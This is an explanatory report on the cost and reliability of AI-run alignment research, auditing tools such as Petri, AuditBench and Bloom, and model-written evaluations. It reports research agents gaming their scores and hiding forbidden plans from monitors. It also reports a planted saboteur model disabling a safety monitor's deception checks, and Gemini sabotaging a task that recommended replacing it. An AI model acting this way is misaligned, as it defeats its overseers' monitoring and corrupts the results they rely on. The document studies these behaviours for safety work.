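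The hourly price was low partly because the agents spent little of each hour generating text. One method took an agent about an hour and a half, including 30 minutes of training, and an agent uses no tokens while it waits for training to finish. Each attempt also started in a fresh session, which kept the history short and avoided the growing input costs of a long-running agent.

The $22 April figure includes the cost of training, which the $4 August figure leaves out. Adding one GPU at $2 an hour would raise the August figure only to $6, which explains just part of the difference. The April agents may each have used more hardware or more tokens, but Anthropic has not published how the $22 divides between the two.

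Two larger runs in August make the hardware explanation plausible. In each, twelve agents spent a week training a much bigger model (32 billion parameters in one run, 72 billion in the other) and tried to improve ten safety measures at once. Each agent had eight H100s, which comes to $20 per agent-hour at the same assumed prices, close to the April figure.

| Run | Agent-hours | Model calls | GPU-hours | Estimated total |
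|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, Opus 4.6 agents | 800 | not given separately | not given | $18,000 (reported) |
| August, one behaviour, Opus 4.8 agents | up to 240 | up to $960 | up to 240 | up to $1,440 |
| August, one large model, Opus 4.8 agents | 2,016 | about $8,100 | about 16,100 | about $40,300 |

*The August totals assume $4 per agent-hour for calls and $2 per GPU-hour. They exclude human time and the cost of scoring.*

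Hardware accounts for about 80% of the estimated cost of a project with a large model, so cheaper tokens would make little difference to the total. Multiplying the $4 figure by the number of agents would badly understate that total.

The estimates leave out several other expenses. The $4 probably covers only an AAR's own calls, not those of the agents that surveyed the literature, approved the code, judged the answers or looked for cheating. In the large runs, each submitted model went through 548 audit conversations. The agents working on the 32-billion-parameter model submitted 340 models that received a score, so scoring them took about 186,000 conversations.

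Repeating experiments also raises costs. Chen and colleagues used 60 runs to compare different ways of starting the agents. If these runs had the same limits as the ten main runs, their calls could have cost up to $57,600, compared with at most $9,600 for the main runs.

Some of this money brought little benefit. In the ten main runs, the agents reached about 80% of their final score after trying a quarter of their methods. If the cost was spread evenly, that took at most $240 in calls per run. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and the 112 models they submitted afterwards were no better. At $20 per agent-hour, those last 80 hours would have cost about $19,000. Nobody could have known in advance that the later models would be no better, but a rule for stopping sooner could have saved much of that money.

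### Did the agents really beat human researchers?

The August study included a larger human comparison than the April one. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten behaviours. These researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours and had up to eight hours for each. Chen's team then coded each proposal and used it to train the target model three times, from different random starting points.

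The best AAR method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. At $150 an hour, a single human idea cost up to $1,200, more than the maximum cost of all the model calls in an AAR run. All 30 ideas would have cost up to $36,000.

But the people submitted their ideas through a web form and could not test or revise them, while the agents could learn from about 150 results. This matters a great deal because a method scores zero unless it improves every benchmark, and only the agents could see a zero and change the method. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea earned a valid score above zero, so the agents needed only one working method to win. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to win.

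The agents also benefited from many chances at a lucky score. Suppose 150 methods were equally good, and random variation in training and testing had a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score would be expected to be about 13 points too high. Bias of that size could explain most of the agents' lead on deception (82% to 68%), but not their lead on jailbreaks (67% to 10%).

Chen and colleagues accept both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer and much more informative test would let people use the same equipment and see their scores. Hiring one researcher for 48 hours at $150 an hour would cost $7,200, plus the hardware. A company that can run agents on 96 GPUs for a week can afford that.

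An experiment that gave some agents human ideas to start from provides better evidence. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement a researcher's proposal faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups ended with similar scores, which suggests that the agents' advantage came mainly from being able to try things and revise them. The result doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups also started with a survey of published research, and people presumably wrote nearly all of that research.

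Results from other groups suggest that agents have more difficulty beating methods that people have had time to refine. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares six agents with the best published human results on six machine-learning tasks. The agents matched or beat those results in 10 of 72 configurations. Eight of the ten were on one task, recognising emotions in text, and on three tasks no agent matched the human results.

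### Which parts of the August setup mattered?

Chen and colleagues also ran ablations with sycophancy as the test case, removing parts of the setup and comparing the best scores after 150 methods.

| Setup | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 23.3% |
| No forum for sharing results | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a survey prepared in advance | 29.4% |

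The table does not reliably show that sharing results or reading the literature helps, because each row is a single run and the researchers say that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these gaps. Removing internet access apparently improved the score by 6.1 points, almost exactly as much as removing the forum reduced it. There is no good reason to think that agents do better without the internet, so the effect of the forum could also be noise.

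Restrictions on the training method had a larger effect. When the agents could only train the target to imitate example answers, they closed no more than 6% of the headroom, however they chose or wrote the examples. Allowing one additional technique, which trains a model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, they reached 26.4%. These were also single runs, but the larger differences make the results more convincing. A team that wants to save money by having agents write only training data, not new training methods, may lose most of the benefit.

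The two studies appear to conflict on whether giving agents different research directions helps. In the April study, agents with different starting points did much better. In the August study, Chen and colleagues tried something similar with jailbreaks, giving some teams five different human ideas, one for each agent, and other teams a single shared idea or none. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared after about 20 methods, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

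There are a few possible reasons for this. The April suggestions were vague, while the August ones were detailed proposals, a type that had also done badly in the April development runs. The August agents also had a literature survey to draw on, which may have made suggestions less useful. Or the April result may have been partly luck. The August comparison deserves more weight because it used seven runs of each kind, while April's used one. Still, vague directions take almost no effort to write, so a team loses little by including them.

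### Can agents align larger models?

The two week-long runs tested whether the approach would work on bigger models. The agents improved all ten safety measures for both models. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Both models still behaved badly in many of the audits.

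The agents found methods that scored much higher on safety than the accepted ones, but these were rejected because they made the models refuse too many harmless requests. This was the reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. On the combined measure for the smaller of the two models, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0.

Another trial came closer to how an AI company might use automated researchers in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment-related training but had not been through most of Anthropic's usual process. To keep the work fast, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method.

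The automated researcher tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production process. That figure seems to count only training examples, and the comparison isn't like for like because the production process has to deal with many more kinds of behaviour than the ten in this trial. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to improve its score on a Petri audit of those ten, and the 65% is a score on that audit. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

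Even so, this result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4 in April, because the improvement on a large production model was substantial. Anthropic has not published the cost. The agent's own calls were probably a small part of it, since testing each solution also required training a version of a frontier model and auditing it.

### How often did the agents cheat?

Agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the April study, they exploited accidental patterns in the datasets, selected lucky training runs and used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified entries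 when they detected cheating, but did not report how often it occurred.

The August study measured how often agents cheated. A monitoring model read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case random variation gave it a better score. In others, it imitated the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. One of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

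At $6 each, those 39 methods wasted only about $234 in calls, but a false result that nobody noticed could cost much more. The 2.4% cheating rate should be read as a minimum, because it includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so. People could check the agents' short papers instead, but reading all 1,601 would be a large project.

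*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous model is safe, even if they never try to deceive anyone. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. Chen and colleagues chose problems with objective benchmarks partly to reduce this risk. Their agents' mistakes usually showed up as low scores, which would not happen in research where a person has to judge whether an argument is sound.

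## What does an audit by AI agents cost, and what does it find?

The August study used Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, to check its trained models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri is free, so a group that uses it pays only for model calls and its staff's time.

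### How Petri works

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description in plain English of a situation to test. One of the built-in seeds is about sycophancy towards a user who is having a manic episode. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains what happens next:

1. The auditor reads the seed, invents a user and writes the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the target receives.
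2. The auditor sends the target a message as the user. It also makes up the result whenever the target uses a tool, so the target can "delete" a file that never existed.
3. The auditor reads each reply and chooses its next move. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. This goes on for up to 30 turns.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy and deception. It cites the messages that led to each score.

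People write the seeds and read the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic said at the launch that testing a new idea took "only minutes of hands-on effort", but this can't include much reading. The company also said the most valuable uses combined the scores with careful reading.

The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), their absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly trigger a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

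### Estimating the cost of a full run

A full default run uses more than 170 seeds, with up to 30 turns each. Meridian Labs warns users to expect "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend" but gives no dollar figure, so the cost has to be estimated.

Most of the tokens come from re-reading the conversation at every turn. If each of 30 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor and the target each read 465,000 tokens per seed (1,000 × 30 × 31/2), or about 79 million for 170 seeds. The judge reads each finished transcript only once, for a total of about 5 million tokens.

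The table prices such a run with Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles.

| Role | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 79.05M | 2.55M | $367 | $91 |
| Target | 79.05M | 2.55M | $367 | $91 |
| Judge | 5.10M | 0.34M | $27 | $27 |
| Total | 163.20M | 5.44M | $762 | $210 |

*Model calls only, at autumn 2026 input and cache prices, rounded. The estimate assumes $20 per million output tokens (five times the input price), equal amounts of text from auditor and target, and 2,000 tokens per verdict from the judge.*

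Each conversation therefore costs about $4.48 without caching and $1.23 with it. Claude Fable 5.2's input and output prices are twice as high, so the uncached run would cost about $1,520 on that model.

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends lowering the maximum number of turns to save money. Without caching, this saves a lot, because a 15-turn conversation needs about a quarter as much re-reading of earlier turns as a 30-turn one. With caching, re-reading is already cheap, so halving the turns saves only about half the cost. Summarising old parts of the conversation also saves tokens but loses detail.

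### How real audits compare with the estimate

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured Petri's token use with models run on their own machines. An average run used 717,000 tokens, of which the auditor used 467,000, the judge 139,000 and the target 111,000. Each run seems to have covered eight scenarios, which would be about 90,000 tokens per conversation. The 30-turn calculation gives more than ten times that number, so these conversations were probably much shorter.

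The target used less than a quarter as many tokens as the auditor, so the estimate above probably overstates the target's cost. The auditor's history also includes its own planning and tool calls, which aren't sent to the target.

At the same Opus 5.5 prices, the auditor and judge in the Gautam study would cost about 18 cents per conversation, or roughly $30 for 170 seeds, not counting the target's calls. A "full run" could thus cost from tens of dollars to several hundred, depending mostly on how long the conversations are and whether the software uses caching.

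A simpler tool may be enough for some purposes. SimpleAudit, built by Gautam and colleagues, used 41% fewer tokens than Petri. Both tools reliably distinguished ordinary models from copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. That is an easy test, though, and Petri's more elaborate auditor may be better at finding unexpected problems.

Published dollar figures for auditing models are hard to find. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives costs for a related job, auditing benchmark tasks with agents running Claude Opus 4.7. Auditing a task cost about 60 cents on average, and a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost $200 to $400. The agents typically read 100,000 to 600,000 tokens from a cache, which cost 5 to 30 cents instead of 50 cents to $3 at the full input price.

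### Why comparisons need many audits

The cost of comparing models grows with the number of targets. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. At the cached prices above, this would cost about $560 per target, and about a fifth of that would go to the extra judges.

Repeating the audits makes the scores steadier but costs more. In the Gautam study, Petri's score for concerning behaviour in safe models differed by 0.38 points on average between a single run and the mean of ten. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.04, but that figure understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten. If runs are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so ten runs would reduce 0.38 only to about 0.12, at ten times the price.

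More audits don't always bring much more information. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested whether filtering training data could prevent bad behaviour. The researchers audited GPT-4.1 and four versions they had trained on differently edited data. They used 100 seeds for each of 15 types of failure on each model, or 7,500 audits in all. At $1.23 each, these would cost about $9,200, but the real figure will differ because the team used GPT-5.5 as auditor and judge.

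The average scores ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 out of 10. Scores for the same type of failure tended to be similar, so the 1,500 audits of each model carried much less information than 1,500 independent ones. The researchers concluded that their filter beat removing half the data at random, but they could not claim it beat leaving the data unfiltered. Adding types of failure would probably have helped more than adding seeds for the same 15.

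### AuditBench: how often do agents find a hidden behaviour?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often audits miss problems, using 56 models trained to have known hidden behaviours. One model withholds information from users who might harm animals. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

The team trained each of the 14 behaviours into four models, two with example conversations and two with fictional documents describing the behaviour. It then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

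The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. Another model then checked whether any of the ten was right.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool configurations and ran each one 16 times per model, for a total of 11,648 investigations. They don't report the cost. At Haiku's price of $5 per million output tokens, the text the agents wrote would cost about $1,460, or 12.5 cents per investigation. If each investigation had 50 steps that each added 1,000 tokens, uncached input would add about $14,900. Running the target models and the extra tools would add to the cost.

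| What the agent could use, besides chat | Correct behaviour among its ten guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing else (default) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

*Averages over all 56 models. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the default as about 37%.*

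The three most successful tools all take the target out of its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, someone else writes the first words of its reply, and it continues from there. The helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and runs them at once, so the investigator gets a wide range of results without thinking of the prompts itself.

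Success rates varied widely between the models. Across all tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They found it in 22.2% of investigations of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. No tool improved on the default by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group, so paying for better tools would have made little difference for these models.

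The success rates are also generous, because an agent gets credit if one of its ten guesses is right. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so someone would have to test all ten. But a frontier model would probably find more than Haiku 4.5, which is older and fairly small. Meridian Labs says that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits.

A stronger auditor may be ideal for finding faults but poor at showing which of two models is safer. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor in SimpleAudit, it pushed the safe models so hard that they all received similarly low scores.

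### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found in AuditBench that some tools gave clear evidence of the hidden behaviour when tested alone, yet did not help the agent find it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest several causes.

Agents often don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway, so they learned nothing new.

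A tool can also mislead the agent. Petri's default seeds are mostly about serious sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as default agents, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering, which changes the target's internal activity to make its answers more honest, did even more harm. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents then investigated these faults.

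Finally, the agent may see the evidence and misunderstand it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. A tool that reads the model's internal features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Another model becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

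The right tool can still make a large difference. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 of 16 when it could see the model's internal features. Text completion with a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs and needs no access to the model's internals, which outside groups often can't get.

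Petri also found some behaviours that chatting missed. Agents given its summaries identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default. They did worse than the default on the animal welfare models, succeeding in 37 runs compared with 60. A group with enough money might therefore run several kinds of investigation and combine the results.

Testing every version of a tool with full investigations would be expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first used 12 of the models to check whether a tool's output contained useful evidence. This is a sensible way to discard bad designs, but the final candidates still need full runs because the tool-to-agent gap means a good result on the first check isn't enough.

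### What a human auditor added

In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its usual audit would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to attempt this sabotage and added two harmless models for comparison. In one transcript, one of the saboteurs had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it responded by switching off the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation.

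An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who normally helps with Anthropic's audits then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

On its own, the auditing agent found only one of the three. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, and the judge had almost always flagged it in the individual transcripts, but it was lost when the software averaged the scores and wrote its overall report. All five models behaved oddly in many conversations, so a few cases of real sabotage barely changed the averages. The researcher found these cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those the judge had marked as bizarre.

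The two hours of reading were probably a small part of the cost. They would have cost $300 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid outside researchers in the August study. If each transcript cost $1.23, the 2,100 transcripts would have cost about $2,600, or five times that if Anthropic made 2,100 for each model. Skipping the reading would have saved at most about a tenth of the total, and the audit would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

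The test was fairly easy in some respects. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and the researcher knew he was looking for sabotage. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

The test was unusually hard in another respect, because the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have caught every saboteur by itself if the comparison had been with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. The result is good evidence that reading the highest-scoring transcripts is worth paying for, but it provides little evidence about models that sabotage work through small errors that look like honest mistakes.

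### Gram: how often does an ordinary model misbehave?

AuditBench and the January test used models with planted faults. Ordinary models misbehave much less often. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated coding and research jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs.

Gram builds on Petri, but its main auditor only simulates the workplace and watches. Petri's usual auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and sometimes pushes the target towards it quite openly, according to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. When the Gram team told the auditor to provoke the models, misbehaviour rose to as much as 8%.

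Much of the misbehaviour seemed to come from overeagerness. Sometimes Gemini noticed that a scenario was fictional and played along as the villain. At other times it pursued its assigned goal so hard that it ignored limits a person would have taken for granted.

Lindner and colleagues also built an investigator agent to find the cause of a particular failure. The agent first recreates the scenario so that every run starts from the same text. It then reruns the scenario, changing one detail at a time. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing Gemini, and it sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. After the agent removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%.

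The rate generally fell close to zero in more realistic scenarios that did not encourage misbehavior. This is reassuring about Gemini, but it makes auditing more expensive because finding the remaining failures takes far more runs.

### How rare behaviour raises the cost

A rollout is one complete run of a test scenario. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of rollouts, the chance of missing it in all of *n* independent rollouts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be 5% or less, so

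*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

A behaviour that appears 2% of the time therefore needs 149 rollouts, and one that appears 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000.

| Share of rollouts with the behaviour | Rollouts needed | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | $44 | $160 |
| 2% | 149 | $180 | $670 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | $1,800 | $6,700 |
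| 0.1% | 2,995 | $3,700 | $13,400 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $37,000 | $134,000 |

*Model calls only, at the estimates of $1.23 and $4.48 per 30-turn conversation with Claude Opus 5.5.*

Very rare behaviour can still matter. If a model has a million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of them occurs 100 times a day.

A small audit that finds no misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety. By the same formula, if 149 rollouts show none, the true rate in those scenarios is probably below 2%, but it could easily be 1%.

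Measuring a change in a rare behaviour costs more than finding the behaviour once. Suppose a new training method halves a failure rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 2,300 rollouts of each version. These would cost about $5,700 in total with caching. Larger effects are much cheaper to confirm. Detecting a fall from 6.2% to 0.2%, like the one in the Gemini budget scenario, would take only about 130 rollouts of each version.

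These figures hold only if the behaviour is equally likely in every rollout, which is rarely true. An average of 2% across Gram's 17 scenarios could mean 2% in each, or 34% in one and zero in the rest. In the second case, 149 rollouts of the other 16 scenarios would find nothing. Auditors should therefore try many scenarios before repeating any of them hundreds of times.

Auditors can also choose scenarios where the behaviour is more likely. An auditor that provokes the target may raise the rate from 2% to 8% and cut the rollouts needed to find it from 149 to 36, but the 8% partly reflects how hard the auditor pushed. UK AISI used another method, starting some tests after sabotage had already begun. In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, which is often enough to find in about 40 rollouts, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage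 of research in any model it tested.

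## Are model-written evaluations cheaper than human-written ones, and as good?

Somebody had to write the scenarios that began each of the audits above. Language models have written test questions for safety research since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used models to generate 154 datasets. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rated the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the answer labels.

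The part that later researchers examined most closely is the Advanced AI Risk dataset. It has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as whether a model wants power or would cooperate with copies of itself. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. An early version of Claude wrote the rest, in four steps:

1. Researchers described a behaviour and wrote about ten example questions.
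2. The model read the description and some of the examples, then wrote one new question per call.
3. A second call decided which answer would show the behaviour.
4. Crowdworkers checked a sample.

The dataset has human-written and model-written questions on the same topics, so the two kinds can be compared directly. In *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, Dev and Hobbhahn (2024) gave both kinds to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the questions measured the same thing, each model should have answered both kinds in about the same way. But the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the risky answer differed between the two kinds by 14 percentage points on average, and Haiku's rate differed by 23 points. The largest gap was on power seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

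A labelling error may explain most of that gap. Dev and Hobbhahn also found that the answer key for power seeking was inverted throughout, and they don't say whether they corrected it before making the comparison. If they didn't, Haiku's real rate on the model-written questions was 12%, which is much closer to 25%.

Some model-written questions also had hints such as "PICK THIS" in their answer choices, some records had answers but no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The human-written questions had problems too. When GPT-4o mini graded every question from 1 to 10, the model-written ones averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2.

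Dev and Hobbhahn then generated new questions with a 2024 model, 40 at a time, and discarded any that the grader scored below 7. They could reduce the gap between model-written and human-written questions to 2–3 points, but only by steering the model towards the topics of the human-written ones. Part of the original gap therefore came from the difference in topics, and neither set of topics is obviously the right one.

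They also suggest a cheap test for bad questions. A model answers each question twice, once as safely as possible and once as harmfully as possible. If it gives the same answer both times, the question probably is confusing, is mislabelled, or provokes a refusal whatever the model's tendencies.

### Are the questions valid?

The most careful comparison is *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), which used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests written by crowdworkers. The tests were CondaQA, which measures understanding of negation, and DROP, which measures reasoning about numbers in a text.

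The instructions written for crowdworkers worked badly as prompts. In the final version, the model drafted eight questions for each passage, and further model calls filtered out the unsuitable ones. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 100 DROP questions valid.

Sixteen language researchers also compared generated questions with the originals, without knowing which were which. They were stricter than the first judge, but about equally strict with the generated and human-written questions.

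| Measure | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions that researchers judged valid | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| DROP questions that researchers judged valid | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o's score on CondaQA | 84.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o's score on DROP | 84.8 | 61.7 |

*The validity figures come from 31 CondaQA pairs and 32 DROP pairs, so the differences amount to one or two questions.*

An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), participants rated model-written questions about people's beliefs above crowdsourced ones and at least as highly as expert-written ones.

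Human checking still matters a great deal. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined tests in Icelandic, a language in which models make more mistakes. Fewer than half of the sampled questions from MultiWikiQA, which nobody had corrected by hand, were sound. The share was much larger for IcelandicQA, where people had verified and corrected a model's questions.

### Are they as difficult?

All five models that Gill and colleagues tested scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by up to 14 on CondaQA. The researchers conclude that models can write valid questions but not yet challenging ones. One sign of this is that the generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, while the human-written ones averaged 27.

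The human-written DROP sample was unusually hard, which weakens the DROP result. On 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, GPT-4o scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated ones. The CondaQA sample doesn't have this problem, so it provides better evidence that generated questions are easier.

An easier test can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. The five models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones. But the generated version had only 59 questions and the top four models were within 4.4 points of each other, so chance could explain much of the change. Gill and colleagues say that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small dataset.

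Questions that are easy for models may be hard for people. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor tried to use ChatGPT to write a version of each of 32 quiz and exam questions and found 24 of the versions acceptable. Students scored 74% on those and 83% on the instructor's own questions.

Asking a model for harder questions may not help, because models judge difficulty poorly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models predict the difficulty of questions in a large reading and writing test. All of them struggled to recognise the hard ones, and GPT-5.4, the most advanced, tended to underestimate difficulty. As models improve, they presumably rate more questions as easy.

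Another approach is to generate many questions and keep those that a strong model gets wrong, but this also selects for faulty questions. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a manual check of 80 generated questions found six faulty ones, or 7.5%. Three had the wrong answer marked as correct, and three had no correct answer. A model judge caught only three of the six and also flagged two good questions.

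Suppose 75 of 1,000 generated questions are faulty in this way, and a strong model correctly answers 95% of the other 925. It will be marked wrong on about 46 sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones. If a team keeps only the questions marked wrong, about 62% of its "hard" test will be faulty. Someone has to check those questions individually, and harder questions take more expertise to check.

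### How Bloom generates a test

Multiple-choice questions mostly measure how a model describes itself. Newer tests put the model in a situation and observe what it does. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, introduced an open-source tool that builds such tests automatically. Petri looks for unexpected problems, while Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, adds example transcripts if there are any, and chooses the models. Bloom then works through four stages:

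1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples, and writes an account of what the test should measure and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the target's system prompt and any tools.
3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each scenario with the target, simulating the user and tools as Petri's auditor does. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
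4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model call summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of rollouts that score at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues built tests for four model behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, sabotaging a long task when told to, resisting shutdown, and favouring itself when acting as a neutral judge. They ran three sets of 100 rollouts for each behaviour on each of 16 models. Designing, refining and generating all four tests took "a few days".

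### How well does Bloom measure behaviour?

Like the AuditBench team, Gupta and colleagues used models with known quirks. They wrote system prompts that each gave a model one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared it with the same model without the prompt. Bloom's scores clearly distinguished the two models for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which was just as common in the unaltered model.

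This is a good basic check but fairly easy to pass, because a quirk that comes from a system prompt is likely to appear often and Bloom already had a description of what to look for. The result is little evidence of whether Bloom can measure a difference between 2% and 4%.

The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With so few transcripts, a standard 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1 would run from about 0.75 to 0.92. Its 0.86 is probably also a little high, because it is the best of 11 results and the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes.

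Results can change substantially with the model used at each stage:

- **Writing the scenarios.** When asked for questions to test political bias, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the other models and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral.
- **Running them.** One altered model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. With Opus 4.1 running the scenarios, it scored about six points higher than the unaltered model. With GPT-5, the difference was one point.
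- **Judging them.** Claude models gave a transcript nearly the same score each time they read it, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

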